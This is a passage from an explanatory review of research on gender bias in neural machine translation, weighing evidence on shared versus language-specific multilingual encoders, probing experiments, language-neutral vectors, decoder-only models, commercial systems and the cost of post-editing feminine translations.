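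Usage explains some of the masculine errors as well. French speakers often say *madame le président*, although *la présidente* exists. Russian has a rarely used feminine word for a driver and, according to the preprint, none for a physician. WinoMT would count a masculine noun as an error in all these cases, even where a native speaker would use one.

The manual study can't explain the gap between the designs, because it covers only occupations that all of them get wrong. It points back to the training text and the languages themselves. Costa-jussà and colleagues do try to connect it to the probe: they report that every occupation on their lists is also among the 20 words that the probe most often misclassifies for some system. But they compiled 16 of these top-20 lists, which together name almost 40 occupations, so a large overlap was nearly inevitable. (The two lists for the language-specific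 system with Russian are also identical, in the same order, which is probably a copying error.)

### Whether the decoder uses what the probe finds

Both the probe and the attention scores come from observing a model without changing it, so they can show that gender information and accurate translation go together, but not that one causes the other. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have criticized attention as an explanation. They reply that vector lengths are more reliable than attention weights alone, because picking the source word with the longest vector matches words between languages about as well as specialized alignment programs do.

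This is only a partial answer. The correct match for the Spanish article *la* is "The", so a system that aligned words perfectly would show the same concentration on "The" that they consider harmful. From good alignment scores, we can tell which word the decoder is translating, but not where it got the gender.

Two of the same researchers, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), gave another reason for caution in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*. They found that attention weights often fall on uninformative source words, and they argue that models use such words to control how much the source sentence counts relative to the words already translated. They still defend attention as a way to interpret translation systems, but on their account a large weight on a word doesn't necessarily mean that the word supplies any content.

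A more direct test is to change a vector and see whether the translation changes. Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2021) did this for French-to-English translation in *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation*, using 3,394 sentences of the form *L'actrice a terminé son travail* ("The actress has finished her work"). The French *son* can mean "his" or "her", so the system has to get the gender from elsewhere in the sentence. In the encoder's last layer, a probe could identify the subject's gender from each word after the subject, and from the full stop, with 85 to 91 percent accuracy. Accuracy was about 50 percent with random labels, which suggests that the probe was not simply learning its own patterns. Yet the system's translations used the right pronoun only 52.4 percent of the time.

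They then replaced the vector for *son* with one from a sentence about a woman. The probe could predict gender from *son* with 90 percent accuracy, but the swap raised the share of translations with "her" only from 13.4 to 17.3 percent. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that the English pronoun's gender depends on several sources, which may include the French noun and the English words already produced. The result shows that a probe can score highly on a vector that has little influence on the output, so the probe scores of the shared and language-specific systems are weaker evidence about their translations. It doesn't prove that the decoder makes no use of *son*, since all the other vectors still carried the original gender.

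In a follow-up without vector swapping, *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, the same group (Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) compared their translation system with a language model that receives only the preceding English words. For sentences in which both the French article and noun are feminine, the language model gave "his" an average probability of 0.158 and "her" 0.022. The translation system, which also had the French sentence, gave "his" 0.278 and "her" 0.216. The French source made "her" about ten times as likely, but "his" remained more likely than "her".

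Wisniewski and colleagues attribute this to training, where "his" is so common that the system can often predict it without using the source, and the encoder therefore gets too weak a signal to learn to pass gender on. Their system translated only one language pair, so an encoder can fail to pass gender on even when it shares no parameters with other language pairs.

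## What other experiments and other systems show

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison between shared and language-specific systems. The closest thing to a replication is in a paper from the same laboratory on a different question. In *Multi-Task Learning for Improving Gender Accuracy in Neural Machine Translation*, Escolano, Jiménez and colleagues (2021) trained another language-specific system as a baseline, using the same Europarl text and twelve translation directions. They didn't train a shared system, so they repeated only half of the comparison. The table compares the baseline's gender accuracy on WinoMT with the figures in the 2020 preprint.

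| Into | Shared | Language-specific | Language-specific, 2021 baseline | Language-specific, with Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 53.86 | 56.28 | 62.7 | 65.48 |
| Spanish | 51.67 | 54.19 | 57.7 | 57.90 |
| French | 45.55 | 45.81 | 48.8 | 49.10 |

The 2021 baseline has the same design as the preprint's language-specific system and slightly lower BLEU scores, yet it is 6.4 points more accurate in German, 3.5 in Spanish and 3.0 in French. Each of these differences is larger than the language-specific system's lead over the shared one in the preprint. Training settings may explain some of the differences, since Escolano and colleagues ended training when the model stopped improving on held-out text, not after a set number of updates.

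The baseline also casts doubt on the apparent effect of Russian. It was trained without Russian, but its scores are close to those of the preprint's system trained with it, including a wide stereotype gap in Spanish (a ΔS of 18.5, against 21.47 for the preprint's system with Russian and 7.64 for the one without). The increase that seemed to come from adding Russian may simply have come from retraining.

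This could also help Costa-jussà and colleagues' case. If the 2021 baseline is more typical of its design, the lead over the shared system grows to 8.8 points in German, 6.0 in Spanish and 3.3 in French. But a second shared system might have improved just as much.

### Remedies from the same group

The 2021 paper was mainly about reducing bias. Escolano and colleagues added small output layers to each decoder and trained it to predict each target word's part of speech, gender, or both, as well as the word itself. Predicting both raised accuracy from 57.7 to 64.5 percent in Spanish and from 48.8 to 54.8 percent in French. In German, predicting part of speech alone worked best, raising accuracy from 62.7 to 68.3 percent.

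These gains are more than twice the original gap between the designs. In Spanish and French they are also about twice the unexplained difference between the two baselines, but in German that difference (6.4 points) is larger than the gain (5.6). Oddly, most of the gain came from predicting part of speech, which has no obvious connection with a person's gender. Predicting gender alone changed accuracy by only 0.5 points in Spanish, 0.2 in French and −1.4 in German, though it cut ΔS by roughly half or more in all three languages, to 7.2 in Spanish, 3.8 in French and 6.4 in German.

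In 2020, Costa-jussà and Adrià de Jorge also tried to reduce gender bias by fine-tuning a system (training it further) on gender-balanced text. Escolano and colleagues list this among the techniques with promising results.

### Other designs, compared on the same text

Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) at Facebook AI provide better evidence that design matters in *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, a study of ways to make translation faster. They trained bilingual systems from English into Spanish and German. For each language, they kept the training text fixed, varied the network, and averaged the results over three random seeds, though they don't report the spread.

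Their test sentences are simpler than WinoMT's. "That physician is a funny lady!", for example, mentions only one person, whose gender is clear. The set has 1,332 sentences that fit the job's gender stereotype and 1,332 that contradict it.

In one speed-up, Renduchintala and colleagues moved four of the decoder's six layers to the encoder, keeping the total at twelve. BLEU fell by only 0.3 points in Spanish and 0.1 in German, but accuracy on sentences that contradict the stereotype fell from 44.2 to 38.1 percent in Spanish and from 39.7 to 32.6 percent in German. Another speed-up replaced the decoder's attention to the words it has already produced with a plain average of them, and the losses were similar. With all the speed-ups combined, German accuracy for women in stereotypically male jobs fell from 31.6 to 14.8 percent.

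An architectural change that barely changes BLEU scores can therefore lower gender accuracy by six or seven points. But none of these changes involves sharing parameters between languages, so the experiment supports the general claim in the title of the 2020 preprint but does not settle the specific one.

Renduchintala and colleagues' results also bear on whether the shared system was too small. They trained a smaller network too, with six encoder layers and two decoder layers. On sentences that contradict the stereotype, it scored 38.7 percent in Spanish and 35.9 percent in German, slightly better than the 38.1 and 32.6 percent of the network with ten encoder layers and two decoder layers. The four extra encoder layers did not help here, and the depth of the decoder seems to have mattered more than total size. However, Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Compressed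 Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, found that compressing multilingual models amplifies gender bias even in languages with plenty of training text. Capacity may therefore matter, although compressing a trained model is not the same as training a small one.

The same design choice can also reduce gender bias in one language and increase it in another. *Why don't people use character-level machine translation?* (2021) compares systems that process text as individual letters with systems that process it as word pieces. The letter-based systems did worse on gender bias when translating from English to Czech, but better from English to German. The reversed Russian result in the preprint had already suggested that a ranking from three western European languages may not hold for others.

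In speech translation, one comparison favors a multilingual system over separate single-language systems. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, studied how systems translate words that English speakers use about themselves, such as "student" in "I am a student". A multilingual system chose the correct form for 77 to 81 percent of feminine words in Spanish, French and Italian, compared with 39 to 50 percent for single-language systems. All the systems learned from the same public corpus of TED talks, but the single-language ones also have a different type of encoder, so the whole difference should not be credited to the multilingual design. The gender cue in this comparison is also the speaker's voice, which a text system never receives.

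Conti and colleagues also counted how often masculine and feminine forms appear in the training text, which the gender papers do not do. For the words in their test, masculine forms make up 68 to 71 percent of occurrences on average. Yet when the multilingual system wrote a feminine form in Spanish, that form was rarer in training than the masculine one 88 percent of the time, so the system had not simply memorized a usual gender for each word.

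### Language-neutral vectors and unseen pairs

One controlled experiment seems to directly contradict Costa-jussà's explanation. In *Gender Lost In Translation*, Cabrera and Niehues (2023) trained shared systems on TED talks in ten languages, with one "bridge" language (English, German or Spanish) in every training pair. They then tested translation between French and Italian, a pair that none of the systems had seen. The test used 278 sentences from MuST-SHE, a set of gender-annotated TED sentences, translated in both directions for a total of 556 translations. The source sentence always shows the gender.

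To the standard network they made three changes, alone and in combination, that push the encoder toward the same vectors whatever the source language:

- They removed a shortcut connection in the third encoder layer, which loosens the tie between the vectors and the word order of the source.
- They added a penalty during training when the vectors for a sentence and its translation differ.
- They trained a classifier to guess the source language from the vectors, and penalized the encoder when it succeeded.

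With English as the bridge language, the unmodified system's output matched the correct translations no better than it matched copies of them with the gender reversed. The output of every modified system matched the correct translations better than the reversed copies, and Cabrera and Niehues conclude that language-neutral vectors reduce the masculine bias. Part of the gain may come from better translation in general, since earlier work had found that these changes improve translation between language pairs not seen in training.

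For a closer look they chose the system that combines the first and third changes. They scored only the gendered words: *C* is the number that match the correct reference, *W* the number that match the gender-reversed one, and *N* the number that match neither. Accuracy and the gender gap are then

$$\gamma = \frac{C}{C+W+N}, \qquad \delta = 1 - \frac{\min(\gamma^F, \gamma^M)}{\max(\gamma^F, \gamma^M)}$$

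where *F* and *M* stand for feminine and masculine words, and a gap of zero is best. The table compares direct translation with translation in two steps, for example from Italian to English and then from English to French.

| Gendered words describe | Bridge | Direct: fem. | Direct: masc. | Direct: gap | Two steps: fem. | Two steps: masc. | Two steps: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone else | English | 42.8 | 56.7 | 0.25 | 39.8 | 58.3 | 0.32 |
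| someone else | German | 40.4 | 50.1 | 0.19 | 43.6 | 55.6 | 0.22 |
| someone else | Spanish | 49.6 | 57.7 | 0.14 | 45.3 | 55.0 | 0.18 |
| the speaker | English | 20.2 | 48.2 | 0.58 | 19.2 | 48.7 | 0.61 |
| the speaker | German | 15.1 | 51.1 | 0.70 | 18.4 | 49.8 | 0.63 |
| the speaker | Spanish | 23.8 | 50.6 | 0.53 | 29.4 | 45.7 | 0.36 |

In two-step translation from Italian to French, an Italian woman's "I felt alienated" loses its feminine ending in English, and the French version needs one again. Spanish keeps the ending, so the gap for speakers shrinks to 0.36 when Spanish is the bridge language. Cabrera and Niehues say that more gender inflection in the bridge language helps, but the gaps for speakers are larger with German than with English, probably because German adjectives and participles in such sentences don't change with gender either. These figures come from only 120 sentences,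 so small differences mean little.

With English as the bridge language, direct translation has a gap of 0.58 for speakers, nearly as bad as two-step translation, even though it never passes through an English sentence. Training always paired Italian with English, which put little pressure on the encoder to preserve gender that English doesn't require. This fits the idea that the mix of training pairs determines how much training an encoder gets in preserving gender.

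Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that a shared system discards features particular to each language, such as gender. But when Cabrera and Niehues deliberately removed language-specific information from shared systems, the systems preserved gender better. Both results can hold. A French decoder that was never trained with Italian can use the gender information in Italian vectors only if they resemble the vectors it was trained on. In the WinoMT tests, the systems translate from English in language pairs they were trained on, and the difficulty is applying the gender of "she" to an earlier noun. Cabrera and Niehues also compared shared systems only with one another, and language-specific systems are under pressure toward a common format too.

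The evidence weakens the suggested explanation more than it weakens the result itself. If gender were among the features a common format removes, pushing harder toward a common format should have made gender errors more frequent.

### From encoder-decoders to language models

Many newer translation systems are decoder-only language models, in which a single network, with no separate encoder, reads the source sentence in a prompt and continues the text with a translation. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna and colleagues compared how three of these models and the encoder-decoder systems from their earlier work translated WinoMT into Italian.

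They used Minimal Pair Accuracy, which requires a system to get both the "he" and the "she" version of a sentence right. Random guessing would score about 25 percent. They also introduced Prior Bias, which measures which gender a system chooses when the sentence gives no cue. To calculate it, they replaced the pronouns in WinoMT with "they" and counted how often the occupation came out masculine or feminine, leaving out translations in which the software detected no gender.

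| System | Type | Accuracy | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Minimal Pair Accuracy | Masculine share without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | decoder-only | 48.9 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 13.1 | 85.3 |
| TowerBase | decoder-only | 47.4 | 78.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 85.6 |
| TowerInstruct | decoder-only | 58.6 | 72.9 | 52.0 | 36.7 | 75.2 |
| OPUS-MT | encoder-decoder | 42.6 | 70.1 | 20.6 | 6.1 | – |
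| NLLB-200 | encoder-decoder | 57.0 | 79.6 | 41.8 | 30.2 | – |
| mBART | encoder-decoder | 60.9 | 83.2 | 46.5 | 38.5 | – |

These systems don't rank by architecture type. The best encoder-decoder and the best decoder-only model are within two points of each other on Minimal Pair Accuracy, and both types include models that score below chance. The bilingual system, OPUS-MT, is last, well behind the two multilingual ones. But the systems differ in training data and size, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of design.

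The three decoder-only models allow a controlled comparison of training, but not of architecture, because all have 7 billion parameters and the same structure. TowerBase is Llama2 with further training on ordinary and parallel text, which lowered Minimal Pair Accuracy by 0.8 points. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, or training on examples of translation tasks with good answers. This raised the score by 24.4 points, which is most of the range in the table.

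Some of the gain is a shift in accuracy from men to women, since accuracy for men fell while accuracy for women more than doubled. The stereotype gap, which is accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype minus accuracy on those that contradict it, is 24.7 points for Llama2 and 26.2 for TowerInstruct. The instruction-tuned TowerInstruct makes much more use of the pronoun than Llama2 does, but job stereotypes affect its accuracy about as much.

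Fine-tuning can have even larger effects when the test closely resembles the training examples. In *Translate With Care* (2025), fine-tuning mBART without changing its architecture raised its use of gender-neutral English pronouns from 0.72 to 93.37 percent in cases where the unmodified systems showed bias. Still, in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (2025), Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that bias has no simple technical solution.

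Llama2 and the Tower models are well behind today's leading models. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez tested somewhat newer ones in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), using a version of WinoMT they adapted to Basque, which has no grammatical gender or gendered pronouns. Their 1,827 sentences give no clue to anyone's gender, so a translation into Spanish or French can't be wrong in WinoMT's sense. Murillo and colleagues instead compared the genders that 15 systems chose with employment figures for the Basque Country.

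Every system favoured masculine forms, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. About 96.5 percent of housekeepers in the Basque figures are women, but the scores imply that the systems used the masculine for housekeepers in roughly 85 percent of Spanish translations. The correlation between the Spanish translations and the employment figures was highest for GPT-5, at 0.49, compared with 0.44 for the much older NLLB-200 and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. Masculine is also the conventional default in Spanish when gender is unknown, so these results show a strong default but provide little evidence of whether the models would use a pronoun if they had one.

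### Costa-jussà's later work at Meta

Costa-jussà later worked on a very large shared system, Meta's NLLB-200, which translates 200 languages, and she is the first named author of the 2022 paper that introduced it. Her group at Meta then built Multilingual HolisticBias (2023), a set of template sentences with separate masculine and feminine translations for languages that need them. For example, the Spanish translation of "I have friends who are orphans" can end in *huérfanos* or *huérfanas*.

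Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues (2023), in *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, which Costa-jussà co-wrote, used the set to test a 3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200. Averaged over languages, it scored 40.07 BLEU against the masculine translations and 28.67 against the feminine ones. As with the Basque sentences, either gender is correct here, so the 11-point gap measures how strongly the system defaults to the masculine.

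Their remedy changes neither the architecture nor the training. They showed the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 eight examples, then asked it for a masculine and a feminine translation of each sentence. Its feminine translations scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than NLLB-200's on the feminine references. On sentences where the context settles the gender, the two models' ordinary translations were about equally accurate. Llama 2 scored 50.0 percent in Spanish and 67.8 percent in German, compared with 52.5 and 66.4 percent for NLLB-200. Offering both versions helps when the source is ambiguous, but when a sentence is about a particular woman, the system still has to work out the gender from the context.

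Murillo and colleagues translated masculine and feminine versions of the same sentences into Basque. Most differences in quality were small and not statistically significant. The masculine default therefore seems to cause the most trouble when the target language requires a choice of gender.

### Commercial systems and the people who correct them

Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, tested whether systems still make gender errors when the source noun itself marks the person's gender, which WinoMT's English sentences can't show. The test used 288 German sentences, in which a female manager is *die Managerin*. When translating into Spanish, Microsoft got the gender right in 62.0 percent of sentences, Google Translate in 66.8, Amazon in 72.7, DeepL in 83.1, SYSTRAN in 94.1 and the language model GPT-4o-mini in 95.8.

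Kappl concludes that the errors come from the models and their training data, since the source isn't ambiguous. The two-step experiment by Cabrera and Niehues suggests another possible cause, which Kappl didn't test for. If a service translates German into Spanish by way of English, *die Managerin* becomes "the manager", and the system again has to work out her gender from a pronoun.

SYSTRAN's results are another reason not to rank designs in general. Kappl describes SYSTRAN as a hybrid that includes grammatical rules and suggests that rules may help with Romance languages, but in Russian it came last, at 37.0 percent. Some of the errors are also measurement failures, because the evaluation software often couldn't find a gender in the translation.

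(Kappl also clears up the confusion over ΔS: the published code of Stanovsky and colleagues calculates it from accuracy, not F1.)

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured the work of correcting gender in translations, which these scores do not measure. They had 88 people correct Google Translate's output in Italian, Spanish or German. Most were professional translators, and one group consisted of high-school students. Participants corrected the translations in each set of 250 sentences once to refer to women and once to refer to men, and nobody saw the same sentence twice. The feminine versions took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes per set, compared with 1 hour 8 minutes for the masculine ones, and needed about three times as many edits.

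Most of the English sentences left the gender open, so much of this extra work came from the masculine default and not from mistranslation. In the one set where the English indicated the gender, which is the closest to WinoMT, the feminine versions still took 36 percent longer than the masculine ones (2 hours 58 minutes compared with 2 hours 11 minutes).

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated prices for the professional Italian work. Under a scheme that charges by the amount of editing, the feminine versions would cost €202.63 and the masculine ones €177.30. The difference depends on a price band that starts at an edit rate of 10, and the feminine average was only just above that, at 10.92. Under a flat rate per word, both versions cost the same, and the translator does the extra editing for no extra pay.

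Automatic scores predicted this effort poorly. For individual sentences, the difference in BLEU between the feminine and masculine references correlated only weakly with the differences in edits (−0.19) and time (−0.18). Savoldi and colleagues didn't examine WinoMT scores and tested only one translation system, so it remains unknown whether a two-point gain in gender accuracy would save an editor any time.
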